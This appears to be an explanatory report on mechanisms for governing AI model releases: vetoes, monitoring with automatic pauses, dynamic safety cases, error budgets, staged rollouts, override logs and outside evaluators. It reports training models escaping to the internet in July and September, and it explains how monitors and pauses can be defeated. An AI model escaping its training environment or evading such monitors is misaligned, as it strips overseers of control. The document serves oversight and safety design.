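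Before the July incident, some OpenAI employees had sincere concerns about how the company tested its models, but no power to make it act on them. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, and that OpenAI added no security measures.

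The vetoes address this by raising a, the chance that someone acts on a real fault. If three reviewers would each act on a real fault 40% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if they tend to give way together under the same pressure to launch, the chance stays close to 40%. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff so that they aren't all held at one level of management. There appears to be no public example yet of a reviewer using the veto.

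These vetoes also apply only to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. A reviewer could prevent a dangerous model from existing by stopping its training run, but would have no veto under the guidelines over a new system prompt or a relaxed filter.

#### Monitoring and automatic suspension

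Monitoring can find faults during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring added 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

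OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September guidelines would rely less on staff, because the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. Knight Capital could have prevented most of its loss with a system that blocked trading until somebody answered the first e-mail about Power Peg.

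Staff can easily defeat an automatic pause by acknowledging alerts without investigating them, or by reclassifying a common alert as low priority. The temptation to do so grows with the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million sequences of actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless sequences, it raises about 109 alerts a day, and staff who dismissed every one would be right about 92% of the time.

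OpenAI says work already stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate control, which OpenAI calls the Control Room, can halt a research project's model outputs within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each project's own shutdown code.

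There is some evidence that the monitoring works, though it comes from OpenAI. The company ran records of the July incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for.

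An incident in September was a fairer test because it was new. A model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, although the model had already reached the internet.

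Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson cites, in an essay, a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Building the control into the systems that run the models would remove one possible cause of such a failure, but the developer would still need to practise using it.

### Safety cases that change with their evidence

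*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition of a safety case that refers to deploying a system "in a given context". If the context or the system changes, the safety argument may no longer hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying safeguards as part of developing a system, so on that view a developer may need to revise its argument when the safeguards change, even if the weights stay the same.

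Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues propose a way to notice this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They would connect the claims in a safety case to measurable indicators, so that software can flag a claim when its evidence weakens. For example, a developer might claim that its assistant won't give novices useful help with a pathogen, and rely on three pieces of evidence:

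1. The model refuses 95% of such requests.
2. A classifier blocks 98% of the answers that the model should have refused.
3. Staff close the accounts of people who keep trying.

If an engineer replaces the classifier, the second piece of evidence expires. The software marks the main claim as unsupported, and the deployment system holds the release until someone has tested the new classifier. Editing the system prompt would make the first piece expire. Changing the app's font would leave all three valid, so that change could ship without these tests.

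This raises r by showing which tests a change has made out of date, and it raises a if an expired claim blocks the release. It would also show developers which changes should invalidate their arguments, which they may not otherwise know. However, someone has to draw the connections correctly. An engineer who doesn't realise that a routing change can let some users bypass the classifier won't connect routing to the second claim, and the software will keep showing that claim as supported.

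OpenAI's September guidelines contain a simpler mechanism for training. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the guidelines say the company should immediately carry out a plan to pause every affected training run. They also call for auditors to have enough access to check that the safety case's argument is valid.

Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise, because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. They had also left open about 40% of the hazards they identified. Updating the safety case more often would not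 have helped much unless somebody was prepared to ground the aircraft over an open hazard.

System safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also found that most publications on safety cases explained how to write them and did not evaluate whether they worked. OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible response to her first point.

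### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, a team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) presents this as a way to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep the service running and know that releases cause failures. If 99.9% of requests have to succeed and the service receives 100 million a month, the team has a monthly budget of 100,000 failures. It can release what it likes while some of the budget remains.

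*The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), also from Google, includes a sample policy. If a service has used more than its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

An AI developer could apply the same rule to harmful answers. Suppose it grades a random sample of 20,000 conversations every four weeks, normally finds 20 harmful answers, or five a week, and sets the budget at 40. A prompt edit then raises the rate to 25 a week. After one week, the latest four weeks contain 15 harmful answers from before the edit and 25 from after it, which uses up the budget. The developer halts new releases at the next harmful answer.

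People agree on the rule's limit before they know whose release it will delay. The rule also gives teams a reason to test better, since every fault that reaches users brings the next freeze closer. But users had the faulty prompt for a week, and a freeze on new releases doesn't remove it. The developer needs a separate rule for when to go back to the old version.

A team can stay within its budget by counting fewer failures. Google's sample policy reasonably exempts some errors, such as those the team miscategorised and that affected no users, but somebody has to decide which errors qualify. Weak monitoring also makes a budget last longer. The people who choose the sample and grade the answers should therefore not work for the team whose releases they might halt.

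An ordinary error budget doesn't suit the most severe risks, because no developer would set an acceptable number of people its model may help to make a weapon each month. The budget could count failures of procedure instead. For example, a developer might allow itself two untested changes to its biology safeguards in a quarter and freeze all further changes to them after a third. Such failures are common enough to count, and the developer could act on them before anyone came to harm.

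Google's books draw on long experience of running services with error budgets, but they don't compare those services with similar ones that lack error budgets. They are stronger evidence that a large company can make the rule work than that the rule prevents a known share of failures.

### Approving kinds of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem similar to that of AI developers when it regulates medical devices that contain machine learning. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety, and this process is slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

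The FDA's guidance of 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, calls for three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together

One of the guidance's examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms if tests show it still detects as many real emergencies. If the manufacturer then discovers that the software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, it has to apply for that use, even if the predictions are good, because the plan didn't include it.

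This arrangement raises r because every permitted kind of change comes with its own tests. It raises a because a version that fails them isn't approved under the plan. Unlike a developer with a frontier safety policy, a manufacturer can't loosen a limit without going back to the FDA.

An AI developer could write a similar plan and have an outside body approve it. The plan might allow edits to the tone or length of answers if the refusal rate stays within one percentage point of the approved version's, and require a new application for any tool that can spend money. Claude Code's 100-word limit would then be allowed if it met the refusal condition, but ChatGPT's payment wallet would need a new application even if it passed every existing test.

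The main weakness is that a change can be sorted into a category whose checks are too light. CrowdStrike put its detection rules in a category that received lighter checks, and a developer could likewise describe a new ability as an integration. The FDA can limit this because a medical device has a defined intended use, whereas people use a general assistant for homework, programming and medical questions. A plan for such an assistant would probably have to define its categories by what a change can affect, such as refusals or the assistant's ability to take actions, rather than by intended use.

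The agency has authorised devices with these plans, so the procedure is workable. No published comparison seems to show whether patients are safer with these plans than with separate approval of each change.

### Staged rollout and automatic reversal

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a change to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and extends it if nothing has gone wrong. Clare Liguori of Amazon describes a strict version in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* (2020). Amazon first deploys software to a small part of one region, where automatic alarms monitor it for errors, and then to other regions in waves. A typical pipeline waits at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the previous version.

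This raises d, since real users do things that no tester thought of. The automatic reversal adds a kind of a that works after release, and it reduces the number of people a fault can reach. How much a rollout adds depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and the developer gives a new version to 1% of them:

| Fault | Chances to see it per day in the 1% group | Time until a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
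|---|---|---|
| Garbled text in one conversation in 1,000 | 100 | About 45 minutes |
| Dangerous help, which one user in a million seeks and always gets | 0.1 | 30 days |

Even after a month, the developer would still need a monitor that recognised the one dangerous answer. A rollout is therefore a good way to find faults like CrowdStrike's but a poor way to find those that frontier safety policies mostly address. It works better if the developer also sends the new version its own forbidden requests during the trial.

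The measure that triggers an automatic reversal also matters. If OpenAI had tied automatic reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update to users' reactions, as measured in its small trial, the system would have kept the update.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty version of o4-mini is some evidence that reversal works for language models, though a server would probably have done it faster. Returning to the old version isn't always safe, as Knight's technicians found when they removed the new code. The developer also has to test the reversal, and keep the old version's weights, prompt and filters together so that it restores a tested combination.

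### Override logs

An override log collects the signed overrides from a release check like the one described earlier. People are less comfortable overriding a check carelessly when they have to sign for it, which raises a. The developer can also use the log to review its tests and its override decisions. If 27 of 30 overrides in a year turned out to be harmless, the tests probably raise too many false alarms. If 12 of the 30 led to harm, the developer is giving permission too easily.

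Hospitals have studied overridden warnings more than AI companies have. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations, and doctors can override the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), by Karen Nanji and colleagues, found that doctors overrode about half of the alerts on outpatient prescriptions. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate therefore can't show by itself whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault, so someone has to review individual cases.

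A log is of little use if the people who could act on it never see it. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded seals on a space shuttle booster, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Managers of the booster project waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last flight in January 1986. The waivers were recorded in writing, but the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider such constraints and waivers.

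A developer could avoid this by sending each override to someone above the person who signed it, and by setting it to expire. An override for a prompt edit might last seven days, after which the deployment system would restore the old prompt unless someone signed again. The developer should also store the log where nobody can alter it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping records of its agents' actions during training in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

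People who want to avoid the log can change a test's limit, or they can describe the decision as something other than an override. When OpenAI's executives told the two worried employees that testing had to go ahead, they presumably didn't think they were overriding anything, because no rule had required the extra monitoring.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Both companies have since acted on their commitments, to different extents.

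CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had hardware and office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

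METR's first large published assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what such access can achieve. The work began well before the September commitment and was separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based this partly on a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data, which ordinary readers could not have checked.

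Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

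| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training; six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

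All this should raise d, because the evaluators may find faults that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to doing this, since it would include information on how test results affect releases.

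Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this account and fear that their dismissal will become an excuse to restrict outside oversight. The firings may also make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

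None of these evaluators is known to have the power to stop a release. They can influence one only indirectly, by publishing findings that would embarrass the company or by convincing someone inside it. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and research on pollution audits suggests that this can make reports less accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

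The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from how the auditors were chosen. AI evaluators such as METR may care more about their reputations than factory auditors do. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can be too lenient when their client selects and pays them, and that changing this arrangement can change what the client does.

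### Audit duties

Transformer reports that from January 2028, under Illinois's SB 315, third-party auditors will check whether AI companies are following their own safety plans. The auditors will not judge whether the plans are adequate. A company that promises to test every change and misses a few could fail its audit, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" would probably pass. This would give developers that already rewrite their commitments another reason to make them vague.

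An audit of this kind can still be useful when the plan is specific. Suppose a developer promised to test every change but released 2% of its 5,000 changes in a year untested. An auditor who examines 150 of the 5,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one untested change (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The auditor needs to draw the sample from the deployment system's records of what reached users, because the test logs would contain only changes that the developer had tested.

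The audit raises r and a for later releases, because people who expect an inspection are more likely to run the tests and sign for the overrides, but it comes too late to stop the releases it examines. Nobody can yet know how well the Illinois audits will work, and the existing American rules on internal use of AI are weaker. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months. Transformer reports that companies can file these reports privately, that a single official reviews them, and that the state can't compel a company to act on them. It also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face incident apparently wouldn't have been reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

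InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more demanding proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want shared standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards. Because they would apply at capability thresholds, a company could presumably weaken a filter between two thresholds without having to show that its safeguards were still adequate.

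### Combining the mechanisms

A developer could combine most of these mechanisms without applying all of them to every change. The table below gives a hypothetical example. It assumes that a verification team outside the product group controls the tests and their limits, that the automatic release check described earlier enforces the results, and that nobody can approve an override for their own work. Overrides need approval from more senior people as the possible harm grows. In an emergency, the developer can always return to the last version that passed.

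| Change | Tests | Who can block | Who can override | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Quick checks for each main risk, then the nightly suite before the edit reaches all users | The server, using limits set by the verification team | The head of the verification team, for seven days at a time | The old and new text, the author, the results, and any override with its reason and expiry date |
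| Serving update | The same requests through the old and new systems by the route that users' requests take; checks of filters and permissions; a 1% rollout with automatic reversal | The server, or the engineer on duty | The safety lead on duty, for urgent repairs only and for 24 hours | Which machines run which version, all settings, alarms and reversals |
| New post-training | The nightly suite, simulated conversations, attacks on safeguards and a light capability test, all compared with the last fully assessed version | The server or the verification team | The head of safety and a senior executive from outside the product group, who must both sign | The checkpoint tested, its differences from the final model, the updated safety case, and both signatures |
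| New base model | All of the above, with expert attacks, human uplift studies and an outside evaluation | The verification team, or any senior reviewer | The board's safety committee, by a recorded vote, and nobody if the model has crossed a severe-risk threshold without the promised safeguards | The safety case, the written dissent and the reply to it, the evaluators' findings including redactions, and each vote |
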